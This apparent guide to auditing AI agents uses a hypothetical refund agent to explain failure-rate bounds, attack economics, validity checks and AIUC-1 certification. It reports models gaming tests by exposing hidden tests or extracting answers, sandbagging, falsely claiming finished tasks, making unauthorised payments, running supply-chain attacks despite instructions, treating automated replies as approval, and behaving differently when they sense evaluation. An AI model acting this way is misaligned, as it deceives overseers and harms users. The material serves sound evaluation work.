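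The Institute published a higher figure on September 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Neither account explains how the 29.2% relates to the earlier 12%. The two sets of runs may have used different challenges or counted different things, so it is safer to compare figures only within each set.

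These rates apply to difficult conditions, in which the Institute had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, which may have changed its behaviour.

The test also revealed a failure that the refund auditor should plan to check for. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the refund sandbox, the script that plays the retailer's staff could answer some requests for approval with an out-of-office message, and the agent would fail if it then paid $450.

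### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the refund agent gets through all 300 dishonest cases without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of failure in each run and the runs are independent, the bound solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

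which gives $p \approx 0.01$, or about 1%. For any large number of clean runs $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$. An auditor who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs, ten times as many.

The calculation assumes that every run adds new information. The auditor may well have written only 60 scenarios and run each of them five times. If the agent resists a forged thread once, it will probably resist the same thread again, so the later runs add less. A standard correction is

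$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 300 runs, five per scenario and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is $300/3 = 100$, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

The bound depends heavily on that assumption. A correlation of 0.1 would give an effective sample of 214 and a bound of 1.4%, and if all five runs always ended the same way, there would be only 60 independent results and a bound of about 5%. The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare. An earlier trial with some failures would help. Otherwise the auditor can report the bound for several correlation values, or write 300 different scenarios and run each once. Writing 300 scenarios takes more work, and running each only once shows less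 about how much the agent varies from run to run. Rewording one trick 300 times would not help, since an agent that sees through the trick will probably see through most of the versions.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the plan. If the auditor never thought of forged threads, the test runs would not show how the agent handles them, however many came back clean.

The ordinary requests have a looser threshold of two failures in 1,000. An agent with exactly two failures has an observed rate of 0.2% and an upper bound of about 0.6%, if the runs are independent. Chance still affects which agents pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 0.2% would fail about a third of the time. A vendor whose agent narrowly fails may ask for another attempt, but repeated attempts give a poor agent more chances to pass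 by luck, so the auditor should count all the runs together.

A small sample can be enough to show that a system can do something. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. If those runs were independent, the same arithmetic gives a 95% lower bound on the success rate of 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. A single genuine success would have shown that the attack was possible, whereas 12 runs of the refund agent without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 22%.

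### From a test result to a risk

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but a dishonest customer can try more than once. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries is

$$1-(0.99)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Published results sometimes account for repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 hostile instructions hidden in content that the model read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are averages over many kinds of attack, so 8.5% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that a few work almost every time and the rest never do. The second possibility would be worse for the retailer, because customers would soon share the tricks that work. The auditor should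 therefore list the results for each scenario as well as the average.

The failure rate in hostile tests is also a poor forecast of how often the agent will fail in use, because the auditor chose those cases to make it fail, while most customers make ordinary requests, such as asking for a refund. OpenAI gives the same warning about tests in which it placed its models in workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 7.4% with one. For Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. These results are useful for comparing models and showing that a confirmation policy helps, but not for estimating how often Astra makes unauthorised payments in ordinary use.

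OpenAI also used Astra to replay 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and had a monitoring model look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour. The replay and the workplace test used different tasks and counted different failures, so their results can't be used to convert a failure rate under hostile conditions into an everyday one. OpenAI treats the replay mainly as evidence about use inside the company.

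To estimate losses, the retailer needs the failure rates and the number of requests of each kind. Suppose it handles 10,000 refund requests a month, of which ten are attacks. If the agent fails in 1% of attacks and 0.1% of ordinary requests, the retailer can expect one successful attack every ten months and about ten ordinary mistakes a month. It would do better to reduce the ordinary mistakes first. But if someone posts a trick online that works 40% of the time and 2,000 people try it, the retailer loses money on 800 refunds, compared with the 20 it would have expected from the 1% average in the tests.

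The severity of each failure also matters. In its replay, OpenAI graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Flags at level 1 or 2 appeared in 13.62% of Astra's tasks, so its rate of misbehaviour could be about 14% or well under 0.1%, depending on whether the reader counts those levels. For the refund agent, the auditor should report the amount lost in each failure and whether a customer could repeat it. A single $15 overpayment and a trick that pays $200 every time would both fail the agent under the scope statement, but the retailer might reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

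Finally, an attack has to be worth its cost to the attacker. If each try costs $c$ and works with probability $p$, one success costs $c/p$ on average. Suppose a dishonest customer spends $1 worth of time and computing on each email. An attack that works 1% of the time costs $100 per success and pays up to $200, so it is profitable. One that works 0.2% of the time costs $500 per success and loses money. If the vendor raised the refund limit to $2,000, the second attack would become profitable too, even though the agent would be no easier to fool.

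OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This cost depends on the token budget for each attempt. AISI found that the cost per success on difficult cyber challenges fell at first as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded, and later rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, so the auditor should compare that cost with the attacker's possible gain.

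In the Zero Energy tests, the median cost of a successful attack was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models succeeded in every completed run, so success rates alone would not have shown this difference. A real attacker would probably pay more, because the Institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than the testers intended.

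## Checking that the results reflect how the agent really behaves

Suppose the refund agent handles all 300 dishonest cases without making an improper payment. That result may be correct but still mislead the retailer if, for example, the agent sent every case to staff or the vendor had seen the test emails in advance. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review a sample of runs for such problems in every assessment. The table lists the main problems.

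| Problem | Usual effect on the result | Sign in the traces | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Ability looks too high | The agent probes the scoring or skips the work | Reviews suspicious successes and reports the score with and without them |
| Refusals | Ability looks too low, or safety too high | The agent declines or escalates cases it could handle | Counts refusals separately |
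| Contamination | Ability looks too high | The agent gives details it has not yet looked up | Writes new cases and keeps them private |
| Broken tasks | Ability usually looks too low | Many runs fail at the same step | Solves each case by hand first |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ability looks too low | The reasoning mentions what a high score would lead to | Repeats the test with the incentive reversed |
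| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour often looks too safe, sometimes too reckless | The reasoning mentions a test, a grader or invented people | Counts such reasoning and varies the realism |

### Successes that came from shortcuts

Reward hacking means gaining credit by exploiting the task or its scoring. Suppose the auditor's program counts an ordinary request as resolved when the case status changes to "closed". The agent could score well by closing cases without paying any refunds. The trace would show a change of status with no refund before it, and the auditor would have to use the payment ledger for scoring instead.

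METR's tests of software skills show how much such shortcuts can change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the expert's time. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores.

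GPT-5.4's results at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted the successes that came from reward hacking. The lower figure could be too high if the reviewers missed some hacks, or too low if the model could have solved some of the hacked tasks legitimately.

METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways, but the treatment of shortcuts affected the results so much that no estimate was usable. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

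| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures. This measures what the model achieved within the rules, but may understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for stealing the answer as for working it out. Discarding them left METR with no data on several long tasks that were important for the estimate. To resolve the differences between the three figures, METR would need tasks without the loopholes. Running the same tasks more often would not be enough, because the figures are based on different definitions of success.

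METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The refund auditor should likewise calculate the result with and without disputed cases, and show the retailer both results if the agent passes in only one of them.

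### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

A model that refuses to answer biology questions looks less knowledgeable than it is. For one biology test, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports the score with every refusal counted as correct, which gives an upper limit.

In the refund audit, refusals would make the agent look safer. An agent that escalated all 1,300 cases to staff would commit none of the failures in the scope statement, so it would pass despite being useless to the retailer. The auditor should also report how many honest customers received the refund they were due.

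Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training or can find the answers by browsing. With the refund agent, the more likely source is the vendor, whose engineers may have adjusted the prompt after seeing the cases from an earlier audit. The auditor can compare results on old and new cases, and should keep the new ones from the vendor until testing ends. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps.

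Broken tasks usually lower a score, because a missing file or a wrong answer key makes good work look like failure. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to handle hateful content worse than GPT-5.4 did, scoring 0.868 against 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A broken task can also raise a score, as when a software project's history contains the solution. The auditor may exclude a broken case, but should record the reason and apply the same rule to cases the agent passed.

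### Deliberate underperformance

A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes a way to test for this by making the incentive explicit. Evaluators tell the model in one version that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, and in another that scoring below the threshold will block it. If the model does worse in the first version, the incentive is probably the cause.

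Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on this kind of test to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5.5 showed no behavioural sign of doing so. It answered every question correctly in both versions of two question-and-answer tests, and scored 99.6% on another test that gave it a reason to stay below 50%.

Apollo also examined the model's reasoning on that last test and found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of samples in the sandbagging condition and 0% of the counterfactual samples. In some of its reasoning, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

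GPT-5.5 did not underperform under these conditions, but the scores do not show what it would do if it believed the threat. The contrast between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself revealed that this was a test, but it does not show that awareness caused the good answers. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would have been right about 99% of the time in those samples. That makes awareness a less likely explanation for the good answers, although the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

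Across all of Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed moderate or stronger awareness of being tested, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. This greater awareness did not make GPT-5.5 honest in every test. It falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### When the agent recognises the test

The main objection to sandbox audits is that an agent may behave well only because its surroundings look artificial. Auditors can better assess this by checking separately whether the agent can recognise a test when asked, whether it mentions unprompted that it may be in one, and whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

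Models are very good at recognising tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

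GPT-5.2 was much less likely to mention being tested when nobody asked. Its reasoning included unprompted mentions in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

There is also evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. This supports the objection more directly than any count of suspicious remarks. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that models may hide abilities in capability tests and appear more cooperative in safety tests.

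But an agent can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a model that concluded it was in an artificial capability test became more willing to try forbidden workarounds. The Claude models that attacked real companies during Irregular's tests also mistakenly believed they were in a simulation.

When an agent's reasoning doesn't mention the test, it is hard to tell why. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 from late in its capability training to its release, using a test in which the model could falsify records. Reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to mention the grader.

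Apollo gave a similar warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that less frequent mentions might only mean that awareness is "less visible to evaluators", as quoted by the news site Forkast. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly that model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo said it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model's awareness was so strong.

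To count awareness consistently, the auditor needs a definition. *Trilemma* (2026) counts reasoning that calls the situation a test, refers to a grader or designer outside the scenario, treats the people in it as invented, or considers how to act because someone is observing. A language model applies the definition and must quote the words that support its label. Words such as "evaluate" are not enough on their own. For example, the refund agent shows awareness if it reasons that whoever wrote the scenario wants to see whether it pays, but only ordinary caution if it reasons that a customer may be testing the refund limit.

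The auditor should measure the frozen version's awareness of being tested, because the figure for the underlying model may not apply. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character designed to be wary of exploitation remarked on the test most openly, and such remarks became more frequent during the session. A refund agent with a prompt full of fraud warnings might behave similarly. The evidence is weak, since each character answered each question only once, in a single conversation.

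### More realistic tasks

The most direct remedy is to remove clues that the agent is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research that identified specialised test vocabulary, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges as such clues. In the refund sandbox, a list full of customers named John Smith would be an obvious clue to remove.

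In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in simulations designed to resemble real use. They built on Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and supplies the results of another model's tool calls. They copied the system prompt style, tools and working patterns of Anthropic's Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, three Claude models had trouble distinguishing these simulations from the AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

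The same simulation was less convincing when the researchers gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, and the models still judged those runs more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between test awareness caused by the environment and test awareness caused by the task. Better tools and more natural messages can reduce the awareness caused by the environment, but some awareness may be unavoidable when a model would rarely meet the task outside a test.

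None of the four models in the study sabotaged the research, but the researchers acknowledge that a model might do so only when it was confident it would not be caught. Two of the models also refused often, which left less behaviour to examine.

This problem is smaller for the refund agent because real customers sometimes send dishonest emails. If an email makes the agent suspicious in the sandbox, a similar one would probably make it suspicious in deployment, so the test is still informative. The auditor should avoid scenarios that read like fiction, though. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that a model in an openly fictional scenario may misbehave because it thinks it has been asked to play a part. Even in a realistic scenario, bad behaviour may come from a misunderstood instruction.

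### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reused real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will reply badly after release, which OpenAI can later check. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

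This largely solved the problem of artificial surroundings. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one.

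Tools make replay harder because a new agent may take actions whose results nobody recorded. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a language model invented the missing results. When it had little supporting information, the judge mistook its versions for the real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model had the original record, the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The judge was another OpenAI model, so a different judge might have noticed differences.

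Replays are poor at finding rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. Replays also need private data, which developers have and auditors usually don't. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts this accurate are useful for chatbots, but they have not shown that public data works for agents.

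The retailer's past emails, with names and addresses removed, may be a better source for the refund auditor. The auditor would still need to continue each conversation beyond one reply. A replay that began after two payments had gone out would not show whether the new agent would have made those payments.

### Changing the realism and examining internals

No sandbox will be perfectly convincing, so the auditor can vary how artificial it looks and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the auditor runs 100 dishonest cases with obvious signs of a test and the same 100 with realistic names, addresses and message histories. If the agent overpays in none of the first set and six of the second, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The retailer should then distrust the absence of overpayments in the artificial version.

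If the two sets give the same result, awareness of being tested is less likely to explain the agent's good behaviour, but the auditor can't rule it out because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. The realistic cases may also be harder for an unrelated reason, such as longer message histories, so the auditor should change one feature at a time where possible.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. They train a probe to detect the activation pattern associated with tests, then weaken that pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) connects test awareness to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging in their evaluations.

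This method can go wrong if the probe has learned to detect exam-style formatting rather than the model's recognition of a test. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material, as Goyal and colleagues found with new kinds of lies. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that a developer who trains a model against such probes may teach it to avoid detection. The refund agent's auditor cannot see the model's internals, so will have to rely on varying the realism of the tests.

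### Ordinary differences between the sandbox and real use

Even an agent that never detects a test can behave differently in deployment, because the work there differs from the test. The bank Nubank has published a study unusually similar to the refund case. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested the bank's customer-service agents on simulated customers and compared the results with real conversations.

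The simulated customers wrote more than real ones. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of conversations, while simulated customers did so in only 22.4%. An agent tested mainly on long, clear explanations may do badly with a customer who writes "where's my money".

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of one agent but swapped the middle two. The researchers call the correlation of 0.74 high, but with only four versions, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance. Later live trials are better evidence that the method is useful. One version chosen with the help of simulation raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 4.90 percentage points. Several of the researchers work for Nubank, and others work for the company that makes the simulator.

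Nubank also used mock versions of tools that could change records, so its simulation, like the refund auditor's mock payment tool, could not reveal faults in the real systems.

The auditor resets the refund agent's sandbox after every case, so the audit can miss problems that appear only over longer use. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on the self-contained ones in its main tests. The refund agent may also behave differently when it deals with other agents. A customer could have an AI agent write hundreds of complaints, or the retailer could later add an agent that approves escalated refunds without anyone having audited the two together.

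Data and habits also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical type of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. In the refund case, a holiday sale could bring products and excuses that were not in the test. The auditor needs more varied cases to account for such changes, and the retailer needs to watch for them after release. A more convincing sandbox would not help with this.

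### Using the result in a release decision

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) had serious doubts about how much such tests can predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

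Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that the results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals that extend far beyond the task. Selsam is concerned that this finding will become harder to repeat with later systems.

For the refund agent, a failure in the sandbox is usually more informative than a clean record. If the agent pays $450 because of a forged approval, the vendor has a specific fault to fix before release, and the auditor can check the fix by running the case again. A clean record is weaker evidence because the agent may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

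Some sandbox results hold whether or not the agent detects that the customer is simulated. For example, a payment tool that rejects every request that would take total payments on an order above $200 will do so in either case. A retailer that doubts the agent's good behaviour can ask the vendor to build this limit into the tool. The retailer can then start with a small live trial, as Nubank did, in which staff check the refunds.

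## What reports and commercial certificates tell a buyer

The retailer must use the auditor's report, or perhaps only a certificate on the vendor's website, to decide whether to let the agent pay refunds. It won't have watched the tests or read the 1,300 traces.

### What a usable report contains

OpenAI recommends that evaluators of frontier models describe the claim, the task content, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks in their reports on agentic evaluations, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The buyer of a finished product also needs to know what access the vendor refused, how serious each failure was, whether anyone retested the fixes, and what the audit left out. The table combines both lists.

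| Item | What the auditor writes down | What the buyer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test and the pass threshold | Whether a pass answers the buyer's own question |
| Tested version | Build number, model snapshot and manifest | Whether the product on sale is the one that the auditor tested |
| Tools | Every tool and permission, and which tools were mock versions | Whether the agent had the means to cause the harm in question |
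| Access | What the auditor received, and what it requested without success | Which claims rest on the vendor's word |
| Budget | Cases, runs per case, steps, tokens, time and cost | How hard the testers tried |
| Elicitation | How the testers attacked the agent and whether they adapted to its replies | Whether a determined customer might do better |
| Validity checks | How the auditor looked for shortcuts, refusals and signs of test awareness, and how confirmed cases changed the score | Whether the score reflects real behaviour |
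| Failures | The number of failures and of attempts in each group of tests, with the loss in each failure | How often the agent fails and how much that costs |
| Fixes | Each fix, the build that contains it and the result of the retest | Whether a reported fault is gone |
| Exclusions | Attackers, languages, systems and harms outside the audit | What still needs testing |

For each group of tests, an audit report needs to give both the number run and the number failed. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 scenarios, 60 of which involve the payment tool, and reports that the agent passed 98% overall. The 60 failures could be spread evenly over the whole set, or the agent could have failed every payment test. The retailer can't tell which from the overall percentage.

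Fixes are easy to misreport because each one creates a new version. If a forged approval fools build 4.2.0 and the vendor repairs the fault in build 4.2.1, the buyer can't tell from the word "remediated" whether anyone tested 4.2.1. In its filing to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends recording the finding, the remediation and the retest together. It also suggests that an assurance record name the version of the assessment criteria, the person accountable for the system, any open conditions, and the system's current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended.

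AIUC would base such records on what the agent did: its tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions it used, and any human approvals. It advises against treating the model's written reasoning as an authoritative account. That advice is sound for the claim about the $200 limit, but an auditor who ignores the reasoning loses one of the few ways to notice that the agent recognised that it was being tested.

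### What published reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. On the card, evaluators describe who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Unlike OpenAI's list, the card also covers what would make the findings obsolete and how readers can request corrections.

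The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points per item, depending on how fully it covered the subject. The scores do not measure the quality of the evaluations, so a report whose authors said that nobody had reviewed their work, and explained why, could earn full marks for review.

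| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of the evaluators | 0.15 |

No report received full marks for either of the last two items. Only three reports, all written by developers, earned any points for describing how the evaluators were selected and paid. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute all scored zero on that item. So outside evaluators were no better than developers at disclosing what a reader needs to judge their independence.

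Only 12 of the 20 reports mentioned any assumptions. Staufer and colleagues had reviewed 25 earlier papers on evaluation and reporting, and 23 of them treated disclosing assumptions as a central concern. For the refund agent, one assumption is that real dishonest customers will use tricks similar to the simulated ones.

The scores cover practice up to February 2025, and some later reports disclose much more about access. METR's 2026 account of the Hugging Face attack, for example, includes the number of transcripts, the days on site and the negotiated redactions. The sample also contains no commercial certificates for agents.

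### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make this difference visible in audits of frontier developers. The levels run from limited to very high assurance, with more access and a more comprehensive assessment at each step, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about the institute that Brundage founded.

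At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, so they depend heavily on what the developer chooses to give them. AAL-2 and AAL-3 provide moderate and high assurance because auditors see more of the company and can check more of its statements themselves. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

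The levels indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves, whether it is good or bad. A developer could fail an AAL-3 audit and pass an AAL-1 audit of the same system, and the failure would be the more reliable finding. The levels do not apply directly to a vendor's product, but the refund audit most closely resembles AAL-1. It covers one build for a few weeks, and the auditor relies on the vendor for the manifest and the reasoning traces. A buyer should also ask for the list of what the auditor saw, since a level alone can omit as much detail as the label "grey-box".

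### How a vendor obtains an AIUC-1 certificate

The July 15, 2026 text of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its filing, contains 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Six of the requirements call for third-party testing at least every three months. Most of the others concern policies, safeguards and records, and some are optional.

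The procedure has six steps.

1. **Scoping.** The vendor and the auditor define the product or agent, review its architecture and agree on the evidence, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, writes that firms with several agents typically begin with the riskiest.
2. **Gap assessment.** Assessors compare the vendor's policies, documentation and safeguards with the standard, and the vendor fills the gaps. Sigman assigns this work to AIUC's team, while Sensiba describes doing it with the vendor itself.
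3. **Technical tests.** AIUC tests the agent for hallucinations (invented facts), prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. The vendor repairs the weaknesses that the tests reveal.
4. **Operational audit.** An accredited firm examines the vendor's policies and procedures, along with its production code, configuration and logs, and writes the audit report.
5. **Certificate.** The audit firm sends its report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues the certificate.
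6. **Retests and renewal.** The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and a full reassessment takes place every year.

Press releases can give the wrong impression of who issues a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to accounting firms, announced a certification "conducted by Schellman", although only AIUC issues certificates.

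The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by a seller of customer-service agents, reports two estimates from AIUC's website, four to eight weeks and five to ten. Both depend on how mature the vendor's safeguards are. Much of the time is spent collecting documents and filling gaps, so a buyer can't infer from the total how long anyone tested the agent.

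The number of tests is also vague. Fieldguide and Schellman both mention "thousands of adversarial scenarios" based on real incidents, while Sensiba mentions thousands of adversarial prompts. One scenario may contain several prompts, so the counts may not be comparable. None of the three breaks the total down by risk or by tool, so a retailer can't tell whether the payment tool was attacked 500 times or five.

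Certified products vary widely. Fieldguide's agents work on audits for accounting firms, while Recraft (2025) describes itself as the first AI image-generation company to earn the certificate. A hostile email to a refund agent can do very different kinds of damage from a hostile prompt to an image generator, so products with the same certificate may have undergone very different tests.

### The requirement to test tool calls

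D004 is the requirement closest to the retailer's concern. It obliges the vendor to have outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information, and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. AIUC also advises the vendor to keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope and results of the tests, and the repairs that followed.

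myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of the requirement, lists D004 as mandatory. The evidence for it is a third-party report that covers the categories of risk tested, the methods, the findings and the deadlines for repairs. A buyer who asks for only one document from the certification file should ask for this one.

D004 sets no minimum number of runs, maximum failure rate or scale of severity. An agent could meet it after 50 payment tests or after 5,000. A single maximum failure rate would make little sense across all certified products, since a wrong tool call might cost $15 in one and expose medical records in another. But without one, the buyer has to look up what failure rate the testers accepted.

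Under another requirement, C001, the vendor writes a risk taxonomy, a list of possible harms graded by severity. The testers base their scope on this list. If the list for the refund agent includes single payments above the limit but omits repeated payments on one order, the tests may miss the overpayment that worries the retailer most. The retailer can ask the vendor to add repeated payments to the list. Under requirement C012, outside experts must test additional high-risk outputs that the taxonomy defines.

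A related requirement, D003, covers safeguards on the tools themselves. AIUC advises vendors to check a tool call's parameters before carrying it out and to cap transactions, but doesn't specify the size of the cap. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. A certified refund agent could therefore pay large refunds without staff seeing them first.

### Before release or in production

A vendor can obtain an AIUC-1 certificate for a product that customers already use. Sigman writes that AIUC evaluates the system's performance "in production", and Recraft also describes the standard as a test of AI behaviour in production. AIUC's filing refers to external evaluation of "the deployed system". Sensiba says the adversarial tests come before the certificate, but they may still come after the product's release.

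AIUC-1 requires testing before deployment (C002), but the vendor runs the tests, assesses any problems and has an accountable person sign off. An example in the standard suggests requiring approval when a change moves the agent's performance on evaluations by 10% or more. In audit terms, the vendor's records of this work are first-party evidence, even if an outside auditor later inspects them.

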